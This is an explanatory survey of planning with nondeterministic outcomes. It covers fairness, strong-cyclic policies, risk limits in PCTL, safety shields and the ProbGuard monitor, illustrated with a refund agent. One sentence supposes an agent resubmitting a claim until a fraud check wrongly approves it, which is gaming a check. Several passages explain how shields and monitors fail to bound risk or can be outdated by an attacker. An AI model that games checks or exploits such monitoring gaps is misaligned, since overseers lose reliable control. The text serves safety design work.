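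*Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) uses this notion to cover strong and strong-cyclic policies with one definition. A policy solves the task if every fair run reaches the goal. If outcomes are adversarial, all runs count as fair, and the solutions are the strong policies. If outcomes are fair in the sense above, the solutions are the strong-cyclic policies.

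The condition has to apply to each state separately. D'Ippolito and colleagues show why a looser version fails, in which an action repeated forever only has to produce each outcome infinitely often across all states combined. Suppose an agent wants two coins to show heads. It picks up both, flips the first, then the second, and starts again unless both show heads. In odd rounds the first coin lands heads and the second tails, and in even rounds the reverse. Each coin lands on each side infinitely often, yet the agent never gets two heads. The formula above excludes this run because the second coin always lands tails when the first shows heads.

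In the same paper, D'Ippolito and colleagues model fairness as a game. After the agent picks an action, an opponent either chooses the outcome or lets the agent choose it. The agent wins if it reaches the goal or if the opponent chooses infinitely often. They prove that the agent can always win if and only if a strong-cyclic policy exists. A strong-cyclic policy can therefore reach the goal despite any finite number of hostile outcomes. Fault-tolerant planning also limits the number of bad outcomes, but the designer has to set the limit in advance.

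### Computing a strong-cyclic policy

Nebel and Mattmüller describe a procedure with two nested loops. The outer loop shrinks a set C of candidate states, and the inner loop grows a set W of states from which the agent can reach the goal without leaving C.

1. Put all states in C.
2. Put only the goal states in W.
3. Add to W every state that has an action with all its outcomes in C and at least one outcome in W. Repeat this step until W stops growing.
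4. If W is smaller than C, replace C with W and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The procedure for strong policies required all of an action's outcomes to lie in the set built so far. Here, only one outcome has to lie in that set, provided that the others remain candidates. As with strong policies, the designer should first delete any fail states and dangerous actions.

For Policy A, C starts as {owed, paid once} and W as {paid once}. Submitting in *owed* leads either to *paid once*, which is in W, or back to *owed*, which is in C. So *owed* joins W, which now equals C, and the procedure stops after one round.

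Policy B shows why the outer loop is necessary. C now starts with *owed*, *paid once* and *paid twice*. In the first round, *owed* joins W because one outcome of submitting is the goal and all three outcomes are still in C. But *paid twice* never joins W, so C shrinks to {owed, paid once}. In the second round, submitting can lead to *paid twice*, which is now outside C, so *owed* doesn't join W and C shrinks to {paid once}. A third round changes nothing, so no strong-cyclic policy exists from *owed*.

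To get a policy from the final sets, the planner records the pass in which each state joined W. In each state, it picks an action that keeps the agent in C and has at least one outcome that joined W in an earlier pass. The agent can then always get closer to the goal, though it may not on a given attempt. The procedure finds a strong-cyclic policy whenever one exists, because the states such a policy can enter all have a path to the goal and its actions never lead out of them. Those states therefore join W in every round and never leave C.

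With n states, each loop repeats at most n times, so the running time is polynomial in n. But n can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description, so newer planners avoid searching the whole state space. They first assume that the agent can choose the outcome of each action, which lets an ordinary planner find a path to the goal. They then plan from each outcome that this path leaves out. If they find no path from one of these outcomes, they forbid the actions that lead there and plan again. *PRP Rebooted* (2023), a planner of this type, keeps a list of forbidden state-action pairs, and its solutions still depend on fairness.

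### Why fairness and probability one agree on goals

If a policy chooses its action from the current state alone, it reaches the goal on every fair run exactly when its graph has a path to the goal from every state the agent can enter. The same condition determines whether it reaches the goal with probability one.

Suppose the agent can reach the goal from every state it enters. Let n be the number of states and p the smallest probability of any outcome. From each state it enters, the agent reaches the goal within n steps with probability at least pⁿ. The probability that it has not done so after k × n steps is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. Fairness gives the same result without using probabilities. An endless run visits some state infinitely often, so it also visits each successor of that state infinitely often, then each successor of those, and so on until it reaches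 the goal.

If the agent can enter a state with no path to the goal, the policy fails under both readings, for the same reason that the readings agree about fail states.

The test uses only the graph, so the exact probabilities do not matter. Policy A would still be strong-cyclic if each attempt succeeded with probability 0.01 instead of 0.9. *Beyond Strong-Cyclic* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) extends this robustness to tasks that no policy can complete with probability one. It defines best-effort policies, which still take advantage of chance in such tasks, and shows that a finite-state best-effort policy remains best-effort when the probabilities change, as long as the same outcomes remain possible.

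The argument applies to a policy with finite memory if we count its memory as part of the state.

### Where the two notions part

In a 2020 paper, Aminof and colleagues distinguish state-action fairness, the formula above, from stochastic fairness, which requires success with probability one under some unknown, fixed probabilities. They show that the two differ when the goal concerns the order of events. Their example has three states and one action, where state l leads to m, m leads to l or r, and r leads to m. The goal is to visit l, m and l in direct succession.

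The run l, m, r, m, repeated forever, moves from m to both l and r infinitely often, so it is fair. But it never returns to l within two steps, because it always visits r in between. If outcomes are random instead, each visit to l gives a new opportunity to return within two steps. If m leads to l with probability q, the run fails k times in a row with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so it almost surely succeeds eventually. Random outcomes eventually produce every finite sequence that keeps being possible, while state-action fairness guarantees this only for single steps.

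The same can happen with an ordinary goal if the policy has memory. Suppose a refund agent pings the payment tool before using it, waits a moment after each ping, and submits only after two answers in a row. If pings alternate forever between an answer and a timeout, the run is fair because pinging yields both results infinitely often, but the agent never submits. If the results are random, it submits with probability one. If the state included the number of consecutive answers, the alternating run would be unfair, because the ping after a first answer would always time out. Aminof and colleagues state that fair and random outcomes give the same result on goals for all policies with finite memory, but their proof works only if fairness applies to each combination of state and memory. This matters more for checking a given policy than for finding one, because whenever some policy reaches a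 goal with probability one, a policy without memory does too.

According to Aminof and colleagues, three groups of researchers confused the two notions in their published algorithms. The first algorithm appeared in *Fair LTL Synthesis for Non-Deterministic Systems Using Strong Cyclic Planners* by Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner, who wanted to solve tasks such as monitoring several rooms, where the agent must keep returning to each room. The others appeared in a 2018 paper by De Giacomo and Rubin and a 2019 paper by Camacho and McIlraith. All three algorithms translate the goal into an automaton that records progress, combine it with the planning domain, and solve the combined problem.

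In the l, m, r example, the automaton has to track whether the run has just come from l, so the combined model splits m into "m after l" and "m after r". In the repeating run, "m after l" always leads to r and "m after r" always leads to l. The run is therefore unfair in the combined model, so the algorithm ignores it and wrongly accepts a policy that fails on it, even though the run was fair in the original domain. Under stochastic fairness the same algorithms are correct, because adding a record of the past does not change any probabilities. A designer whose tools behave randomly can therefore keep using these algorithms.

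For simple goals, both versions of fairness take exponential time in the worst case. For goals in temporal logic, both can take time doubly exponential in the length of the goal. Measured against the size of the domain description, exponential time is enough for stochastic fairness. For state-action fairness, the corrected algorithm by Aminof and colleagues needs nondeterministic exponential time, a class that relates to exponential time as NP relates to polynomial time. They leave open whether ordinary exponential time is enough. Adding the fairness formula to the goal would be worse, because the formula has a part for every transition and can be exponentially long. Aminof and colleagues conclude that stochastic fairness is better behaved than state-action fairness.

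### When bad luck does not end

Both versions fail if a tool keeps failing for a reason the model does not include. In *Generalized Planning with Loops under Strong Fairness Constraints*, De Giacomo, Patrizi and Sardina compare a mechanical slot machine with an electronic one that may have a bug. Both have the same description in the model, in which a player can win or lose on each turn. But a bug could prevent the electronic machine from ever producing a win, however many turns the player takes. They therefore let the designer state which outcomes must recur, instead of assuming that all of them do.

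A refund to a closed bank account is like the faulty machine. Suppose that one customer in a hundred has closed their account, and that submissions to open accounts fail independently with probability 0.1. After three failures, the probability that the account is closed is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91.

A fourth attempt is then probably useless. The agent makes it anyway under Policy A, because it is back in *owed* and the policy doesn't count failures. A better model would give the agent a way to check the account or ask for a new one.

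A tool's chance of success can also shrink with each attempt without ever reaching zero. If the k-th attempt succeeds with probability 1/(k + 1)², the probability that all attempts fail is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2, so half of the customers would never get their money. The argument that retrying eventually succeeds with probability one requires the chance of success to stay above some fixed positive number, which may not be true of a service that blocks clients for retrying too often.

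An attacker has no reason to be fair. Someone who controls a web page that the agent needs can return "temporary error, please retry" on every visit, and the agent will spend time and money until something outside the policy stops it. Nebel and Mattmüller point out that fairness is incompatible with treating outcomes as an opponent's moves, since the opponent could permanently rule some of them out. An attacker could also let every outcome recur and still block progress. In the coin example, each coin showed both sides again and again while the agent made no progress, so a log in which every outcome recurs does not prove that a retry loop will end. A finite log also cannot confirm or refute fairness, because it could be the start of a fair run or an unfair one.

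Assuming fairness can also produce strange plans, because a plan can rely on an action eventually failing as well as eventually succeeding. Camacho and McIlraith, in *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption*, give an example with two blocks. Block A is on top of block B, and the goal is to get A onto the table. The robot's gripper may drop a block onto the table when trying to pick it up. One strong-cyclic plan picks up A and puts it back on B repeatedly until the gripper happens to drop it. The sensible plan picks up A and puts it on the table, which also works if the gripper drops it. Similarly, a refund agent could keep resubmitting a claim that a fraud check should reject until the check wrongly approves it.

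### Relying on fewer outcomes

Camacho and McIlraith address this by labelling each outcome reliable or unreliable, according to whether the agent may count on it. If the agent keeps taking an action, its reliable outcomes must occur infinitely often, while the others may or may not recur. Labelling every outcome reliable gives ordinary fairness. In the block example, they label the drop unreliable, which rules out the plan that waits for it.

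They pay particular attention to policies they call normative solutions, in which each action has exactly one intended outcome and all its other outcomes are faults. The agent must be able to reach the goal through intended outcomes alone from every state it can enter, including through a fault. The policy then tolerates any finite number of faults, without the designer having to choose a limit beforehand. Policy A qualifies if *paid once* is the intended outcome and *nothing happened* is the fault.

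To find a normative solution, the planner first looks for a path to the goal made up of intended outcomes. It leaves the states that faults can lead to until last, so that its plans for them are more likely to return the agent to the original path than to start a separate route. If it finds no path from some state, it forbids the actions that lead there and starts again.

Camacho and McIlraith compared this method with PRP, the predecessor of *PRP Rebooted*, on 14 block-stacking problems, with ten runs on each. The two planners produced policies of the same average size on 11 problems, and Camacho and McIlraith suspect that PRP's policies for these were already normative. Neither method consistently produced smaller policies on the other three. The normative policy averaged 97 entries compared with PRP's 120 on one problem, and 119.5 compared with PRP's 97 on another. The new method usually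 took two to three times as long as PRP, but on the largest problem it took 37 seconds instead of 4. These measurements show that such policies are practical to compute, but not how much more often they succeed when faults are persistent, because the experiment did not execute them against such faults.

The approach also keeps part of the original assumption, because a normative policy no longer depends on lucky accidents but still works only if the faults end. If the bank account is closed or an attacker blocks every submission, Policy A loops as before.

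### Adding a deadline

Even when fairness holds, a policy may take too long to reach its goal. Suppose a builder needs 50 cards for a house, each card stays in place with probability 1/2, and any slip brings down the whole house. Starting again after each collapse is a strong-cyclic policy and succeeds with probability one. The expected number of placements for n cards, each with success probability p, is (p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p), which here is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵. At one card per second, that takes about 71 million years.

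The usual fix is to set a deadline, such as three tries, which Policy A meets with probability 0.999 if attempts are independent. To keep the probability of missing the deadline at or below ε, the agent needs at least ln ε / ln(1 − p) attempts, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With a tool whose p is 0.01, the shop would need to allow 688 tries to reach the same 0.999. An analysis that assumes only fairness gives the same result for both tools, although the second is hardly usable.

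Fairness also can't guarantee that the agent meets a deadline that an opponent could make it miss, because a deadline adds something to avoid, which is running out of time before reaching the goal. An opponent can make Policy A miss every deadline by choosing "nothing happened" until the time is up. To promise the customer a date, the shop needs either a fallback that always works, such as the clerk, or an estimate of how often the payment tool fails.

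## Giving outcomes probabilities and limiting the risk

Besides helping to set deadlines, an estimate of how often a tool fails lets a designer accept a small, stated risk of harm, which is sometimes the only way to get anything done. If the shop's only payment tool lacks duplicate protection and no clerk is available, the only way for the agent to be certain it won't pay twice is not to pay at all. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield that permits only the actions with the lowest possible risk. In one test problem, a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, the shield allowed 2% of the moves that a goal-seeking agent proposed.

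### Agents that sample their output

A language model writes its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every text within the length limit has some chance of appearing, including every tool call the agent could write.

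A refund agent that samples its actions and has access to an unprotected payment tool has some chance, perhaps one in a billion, of submitting the same refund twice for no reason. A limit of zero on that chance rules out this agent and every other sampling agent with the same tools and no outside check, however well trained. Dantas and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different action sequences on different runs, and conclude that safety properties for such agents should include probabilities.

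The argument is weaker for agents that do not sample freely. Many services draw only from the most probable tokens and give the rest a probability of zero. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output, though rounding differences on the server can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. The input is still uncertain, because customers word their complaints differently and tools return different results. To rule out harm, the designer would have to know that no possible input leads to a harmful output, and nobody can check every input. Deterministic output can also be consistently bad. In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a household agent run at temperature 0 without a monitor behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases.

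Restricting the agent's tools does more, because it makes the harmful action impossible whatever the model writes. If the program that forwards refund requests attaches the idempotency key itself, the agent cannot submit a request without one. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that uses a logic solver while the model is writing to rule out tokens that would break a rule about the order of actions. This raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's task score also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because the model writes a permitted call in place of the forbidden one.

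With restrictions like these, sampling is no longer a reason to accept some risk. The tools can still be a reason, because an unprotected service may carry out one request twice however the agent's output is restricted.

### Stating the limit

In a Markov decision process, let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. A specification with a risk limit v has the form

Pr(a run from s₀ under policy π ever enters a fail state) ≤ v,

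where s₀ is the initial state. Whether any policy can meet the limit depends on the least achievable risk R(s). It is 1 for every fail state, and for every other state

R(s) = min over available actions a of [ sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × R(s′) ].

This is the equation for the safe region, with an average over the outcomes in place of the maximum. It can again have several solutions, and R is the smallest. A program can approximate R by starting with 1 at the fail states and 0 elsewhere, then recomputing the values until they barely change. An agent that always takes an action attaining the minimum has risk R(s₀), so some policy meets the limit if and only if R(s₀) ≤ v.

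If the shop has only the unprotected tool and the agent must keep trying until the shop has paid, Policy B is the only option. R(owed) is then the risk calculated earlier for that policy, 0.001/0.901, or about 0.00111. This is within a limit of 1% but above a limit of 0.1%. In 10,000 refunds, the shop should expect about 11 double payments.

Each submission under Policy B pays twice with a probability of exactly 0.1%, but failed attempts lead to more submissions, so the policy exceeds the 0.1% limit. An agent that gave up after one attempt would meet the limit, but 9.9% of customers would get no refund. A second attempt would cut that share to about 1% but raise the risk to 0.1099%, which is over the limit. Giving up sooner makes a risk limit easier to meet, so the specification also needs a minimum probability of reaching the goal.

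Designers can write both requirements in Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic, or PCTL, a temporal logic that attaches probability bounds to claims about the future. With F for "eventually", the shop could require:

- P≤0.01 [F paid twice]: the probability of ever paying twice is at most 1%;
- P≥0.99 [F paid once]: the probability of eventually paying correctly is at least 99%;
- P≥0.99 [F≤3 paid once]: the probability of paying correctly within three steps is at least 99%.

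Policy B satisfies all three. It eventually pays correctly with probability 0.9/0.901, or about 0.9989, and does so within three submissions with probability 0.998. Model checkers such as PRISM compute these figures. For a fixed policy, the computation time grows polynomially with the number of states.

PCTL formulas can contain one another, which makes it easy for a designer to require more than intended. With G for "always", the formula P≥1 [G P≤0.01 [F paid twice]] requires the remaining risk to stay at or below 1% at every point of the run. This amounts to a limit of zero, though the formula looks only slightly stricter than the first requirement. The risk is 1 in the state *paid twice*, so a policy satisfies the formula only if it has no chance of entering that state. A limit above zero therefore has to apply from a stated starting point, such as the moment the customer complains.

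### Naming the unit

A figure like 0.1% also needs a unit. The same policy gives very different numbers depending on what the shop counts:

| Unit | Chance of at least one double payment under Policy B |
|---|---|
| One submission | 0.1% |
| One refund | 0.11% |
| 100 refunds | 10.5% |
| 10,000 refunds | over 99.99% |

The last two rows assume that refunds are independent. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a year and wants at most a 1% chance of any double payment in that time, it needs a limit of about one in a million per refund. Policy B's risk is more than a thousand times that limit. Dividing the yearly limit by the number of refunds gives a low enough limit per refund even if refunds are not independent, because the probability that at least one goes wrong is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities.

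Dependence between failures matters more when many shops run the same agent. Suppose each refund has an independent 1 in 901 chance of being paid twice, or a faulty update has a 1 in 901 chance of doubling every refund in the fleet. The risk per refund and the expected number of double payments are the same. But the first case causes steady, small losses, while the second usually causes none and occasionally bankrupts someone. Only a limit that applies to the whole fleet can rule out the second case while allowing the first.

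An agent that runs indefinitely, such as one that watches accounts for fraud, needs a limit on the probability of harm over a set period. If its risk of causing harm each day is at least some fixed positive amount, whatever happened before, it will almost surely cause harm eventually. It then fails any limit below 1 on the probability of ever causing harm, though it may meet a yearly limit.

### What a shield can and cannot enforce

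A designer who uses a shield does not have to verify the agent itself. Heck and colleagues say a shield should be safe, meaning that any policy meets the limit once the shield has corrected its actions. It should also be as permissive as possible, meaning that it never changes an action of a policy that already meets the limit.

When the risk limit is zero, a classical shield can enforce it without ruling out any acceptable policy. The shield allows an action exactly when all its possible outcomes lie in the safe region. If any outcome lies outside that region, no later behaviour can bring the risk back to zero, so no acceptable policy would take the action. The shield can therefore check each action separately.

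For limits strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee both. Their example has a limit of 0.5. A fair coin sends the agent to a left or a right state, and each of these offers a harmless action and one that leads straight to the fail state. The agent's risk depends on what it would do in each:

| Left state | Right state | Risk | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
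| Harmless | Harmless | 0 | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmful | 1 | No |

Suppose the coin sends the agent left and the agent proposes the harmful action. If the shield blocks this action, it interferes with the policy in the second row, which meets the limit. A fully permissive shield must therefore allow it, and for the same reason it must allow the harmful action on the right. But then the shield also leaves the policy in the last row unchanged, and that policy has a risk of 1. Adding a random step at the start adapts the example to any other limit.

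Enforcing the limit is difficult for a shield because the limit covers every way the run could have gone, and the shield observes only the actual run. The proof assumes that the shield has no other information about the policy. The difficulty would not arise if somebody could find out in advance what the agent would do after the other result of the coin toss.

The delta-shield, a popular compromise, checks actions one step at a time. It allows an action if δ times the least achievable risk after the action is no larger than the least achievable risk in the current state, where δ is a parameter between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the least achievable risk.

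Heck and colleagues show with a three-stage example why this gives no overall guarantee. In each of the first two stages, the agent can choose between a harmless action and a risky one that fails with probability 0.1. The third stage has an unavoidable failure probability of 0.1. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 10% at every stage, and a risky action raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. That is less than double, so a delta-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both risky actions. Either action alone would keep the total risk under a limit of 20%, but taking both raises it to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. With 20 such optional stages, the shield would allow all 20 risky actions, and an agent that took them all would have a total risk of 89%.

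The delta-shield can also be too strict. When the least achievable risk is zero, every positive δ blocks all risky actions, however small the risk. A variant limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio.

### Keeping a budget

One response to the three-stage example is to add up the risks. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues starts with a budget of v − R(s₀), where v is the limit and R(s₀) is the least achievable risk. For each action, it multiplies the increase in the least achievable risk by the probability of having reached that point, and subtracts the result from the budget. When the next action would exceed the remaining budget, the shield allows only the safest actions.

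With a limit of 20% in the three-stage example, the budget is 10 percentage points. The first risky action adds 9 points of risk. The second would add 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 more, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 19%. In the coin example, however, the harmful action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on either side, which is exactly the budget, so the shield allows it on both. The calculation counts only the risk added on the branch that the agent sees and assumes that the agent is perfectly careful everywhere else. An optimistic shield therefore never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it allows some policies that exceed it.

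The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent does the worst possible thing in every branch it does not visit. It permits a risky action only when the agent's choices so far have brought even this worst case within the limit. Suppose an agent in the three-stage example takes the first risky action half the time. The optimistic shield allows this because it uses only 4.5 of the 10 points. The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case of 27.1%, which has to fall by 7.1 points to reach the limit. Taking the first risky action only half the time lowers it by 4.05 points, so the shield intervenes. Pessimistic shields always keep the risk within the limit, but in the coin example one would block the harmful action on both sides and use none of the allowed risk.

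A better solution for the coin example is to decide in advance how much risk the agent may take on each side. The shield could allow the harmful action on the left and never on the right, or allow it with probability p on the left and 1 − p on the right. Either way, the total risk is at most 0.5, and the shield could not accept any further policy without exceeding that limit. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated. They prove that one always exists, but they have no general algorithm for finding one, and a problem usually has many. Choosing between them can be a question of fairness. If left and right stood for two groups of customers, the designer would be deciding which group bears the risk.

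They get close to a saturated shield by building one from logs. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the logged situations and the actions the agent proposed in them. They add each proposed action to the shield if even the worst policy the enlarged shield allows would stay within the risk limit. The order matters because actions added early leave less of the allowed risk for later ones.

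The same procedure can run while the agent works, provided that the shield changes only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, the shield would fail again in the coin example. It could allow the harmful action on whichever side the coin sent the agent to, and so never block an agent with a risk of 1.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a power management problem, with several agents and limits. The table shows some of the results for agents trained to pursue their task without regard to safety. The first figure in each cell is the risk, and the second is the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

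| Task and limit | No shield | Classical | Delta-shield limiting the increase | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% | 10.0% / 20.2% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 5.0% / 84.8% |
| Smaller drone task, 20% | 24.0% | 0% / 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Larger drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

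The shields built from logs use the whole risk budget and never exceed it. The delta-shield's effect varied by task. It was as strict as the classical shield in the corridor and had no effect in the next two tasks, but in the larger drone task it did better than the shield built from logs on both counts. A designer cannot tell from δ which result to expect. The optimistic shield sometimes far exceeded the limit, with a risk of 58.6% in the larger drone task, while the pessimistic shield permitted almost exactly the same actions as the classical one. Shields that learned during operation allowed slightly fewer actions than those built beforehand.

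The main requirement is data. Each shield in the last column was built from a million recorded steps, although in most cases about 40,000 steps were enough to allow nearly as many actions. Speed was not a problem, as even the slowest shield handled about 700 actions per second, and the largest model had 87,000 states. But all four tasks are small simulated worlds in which every probability is known exactly, and the guarantees depend on those exact probabilities.

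### Where the probabilities come from

The shop doesn't know the exact probabilities for its payment tool. If each submission pays twice with probability d and does nothing with probability f, Policy B has a risk of d/(1 − f). An update to the tool that raised d from 0.001 to 0.01 would raise the risk to 1.1%, so the policy would exceed the 1% limit even though the agent hadn't changed. A designer can allow for some error by using a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, but still needs a way to estimate the range.

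The obvious source for the probabilities is the agent's own record. Wang and colleagues built ProbGuard, a monitor that learns a Markov chain from that record. A Markov chain is a Markov decision process with no choices left, so its transition probabilities reflect both the agent's decisions and the behaviour of its surroundings.

An expert first picks a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state of the chain. The program then counts how often the recorded runs move from one state to another. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, a probability of 16.85%. Before computing the probabilities, the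 program adds one to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that a transition missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.

During operation, the monitor looks up the current state and uses PRISM to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe from there. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, learning each chain from 30 runs:

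| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Unlike the shields, ProbGuard has a chain that describes how the agent would behave in other situations, so the impossibility result does not apply to it. If the chain were exact and stopping were always harmless, the stop rule would keep the overall risk at or below 1 − θ. It would immediately end any run whose predicted chance of staying safe starts below θ, and any other run would have a risk of at most 1 − θ even without a monitor. All four stop settings stayed within this limit. With the warning, 14.07% of runs were unsafe at θ = 0.9, above the 10% limit, since the agent may read the warning and carry on. Stopping can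 also cause harm, for example when a robot halts with the stove on.

The second test used a driving simulator whose driving software contains no language model. With a threshold of θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives. In seven scenarios it gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning before a collision or traffic violation, though 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful. Higher thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but the false alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and to 100% at θ = 0.7.

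Wang and colleagues also give a statistical bound. With enough runs, the learned chain's probability of staying safe differs from the true one by at most ε, except with probability δ (unrelated to the δ of the delta-shield). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For driving, a weaker version of the guarantee needs between 185 and 1,016 runs. Their experiments used 30 runs in both cases, so the bound does not cover the chains they tested. They say they wanted to see whether the monitor is useful with little data. An error of ten percentage points would also be far too large for checking a limit of 1%, and a smaller ε needs many more runs.

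The bound assumes that the chosen questions capture everything relevant about the situation, so more runs would not remove every error. A refund monitor that uses one state for both open and closed bank accounts would predict the same chance of success after three failures as before the first. Even with a million recorded runs, the chain would reproduce the average over all customers precisely but be wrong about a customer whose account is closed. Wang and colleagues list this as a threat to their results.

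The chain also describes one agent under the conditions in which its behavior was recorded. ProbGuard does not update the chain during operation, so a new model version, a different prompt or a change in the tools can make the figures obsolete. An attacker can do the same deliberately by creating situations that were rare or absent in the records.

### How far the field has got

Few researchers have tried to set risk limits for language-model agents. Of the 38 studies in the review by Dantas and colleagues, 13 use temporal logic without probabilities as their formal basis and only one, ProbGuard, uses a probabilistic model. Dantas and colleagues also mention AgentGuard, which is not among the 38. It learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and checks numerical properties against it. The reviewers list probabilistic specification among ten open problems and suggest writing rules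 such as "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01".

The count is probably somewhat too low. When three of the reviewers repeated the search, they found ten relevant papers that the review had missed, including AgentGuard and ShieldAgent. Wang and colleagues write that ShieldAgent uses probabilities to decide which safety rules apply. Dantas and colleagues also write that no included study checks agent plans with PRISM-style PCTL, although ProbGuard runs PCTL queries in PRISM at every decision or looks up stored results. Even with these corrections, the count is only a handful of systems.

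Dantas and colleagues recommend probabilistic monitoring for driving, medicine and financial transactions, partly because it comes with statistical bounds on its accuracy. But they rate the certainty of the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "Very Low", because it comes from one study in two domains. If each chain is learned from 30 runs, a shop could use such a monitor as an extra alarm, though its figures would not prove that the agent meets a 1% limit.

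## Using a different assumption for each source of uncertainty

A shop may have good records of how often its payment tool fails, yet no way to predict what a particular customer will do. If the designer treats both as opponents, the planner may find no policy, but if the designer treats both as fair, it may return a policy that any uncooperative customer can block. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2022) point out in *FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* that most planners have a single assumption built into their algorithm, so the designer has to treat both the same way. FOND stands for "fully observable non-deterministic", the kind of planning described so far. Several models instead let the designer choose an assumption for each source of uncertainty.

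### Labelling each action fair or unfair

*Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (Geffner and Geffner, 2018) introduced dual FOND planning, in which the designer labels each action fair or unfair. An opponent picks the outcomes of the unfair actions. A policy solves the task if it reaches the goal on every run that respects these labels. Dual FOND planning is therefore the same as strong-cyclic planning when every action is fair, and the same as strong planning when none are.

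The example is a grid with three rows and two columns. The agent starts in the middle row on the left, facing an adversary on the right, and wants to reach the right-hand column. It can wait, cross to the opposite cell if that cell is empty, or try to move up or down, which takes it zero, one or two cells. The adversary moves at most one cell up or down each turn, and its moves, unlike the agent's, are not fair.

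The solution is for the agent to move up and down until it is two rows away from the adversary, and then cross. An adversary that follows the agent into the top row can't get back to the bottom row in one turn. If the adversary stays in the middle row, the cell opposite the agent is free as soon as the agent reaches the top or bottom.

This policy is not strong, because the agent's own moves might always fail. It is strictly strong-cyclic, since the agent can still reach the goal from every state, although Geffner and Geffner say it is not. The policy of waiting until the adversary steps aside is also strong-cyclic, but a stubborn adversary defeats it. A strong planner rejects both policies and a strong-cyclic planner accepts both, so only the mixed labels distinguish the good policy from the bad one.

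A policy solves a dual task exactly when we can give every state it can enter a number d(s) that meets three conditions:

- d(s) is 0 at the goal;
- if the policy takes a fair action in s, at least one possible next state has a lower number than s;
- if it takes an unfair action in s, all possible next states have lower numbers than s.

An unfair action therefore brings the agent closer to the goal whatever the opponent picks, while a fair action only has to offer a chance of getting closer. Geffner and Geffner find policies by giving such conditions to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values making a logical formula true. Only one part of the formula changes between strong, strong-cyclic and dual planning. Their planner solved versions of the example with up to ten rows, but in strong-cyclic tests it had difficulty with policies that needed more than about 30 memory states.

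### A customer who delays confirmation

The refund example shows the same effect with one more rule. The shop has no clerk, and the customer must confirm where the money should go before the agent can submit the refund. The payment tool is fair, but the customer can delay the confirmation at will. After three unanswered reminders, the shop's rules let the agent refund the card used for the purchase.

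| Policy | Everything adversarial | Everything fair | Tool fair, customer adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind until the customer confirms, then follow Policy A | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Remind up to three times, then follow Policy A | Fails | Works | Works |
| Remind up to three times, then follow Policy B | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Policy A, which resubmits with duplicate protection, fails in the first column because an opponent who controls the tool can block every submission. Policy B, which resubmits without this protection, can pay twice under any assumption.

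The numbers d(s) explain the last column. *Paid once* gets 0, and the state in which the agent may submit gets 1. With one reminder left, the agent may submit next whether or not the customer answers, so that state gets 2. The states with two and three reminders left get 3 and 4. If the agent sends reminders without limit, an unanswered reminder leaves it in the same state, so that state's number would have to be lower than itself, which is impossible.

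The limit on reminders still works if a failed submission cancels the confirmation and the agent has to start again with three reminders. A submission is fair, so only one of its outcomes has to have a lower number. The customer can delay each attempt by three reminders but can't prevent it, and eventually an attempt succeeds.

### Fairness that depends on other actions

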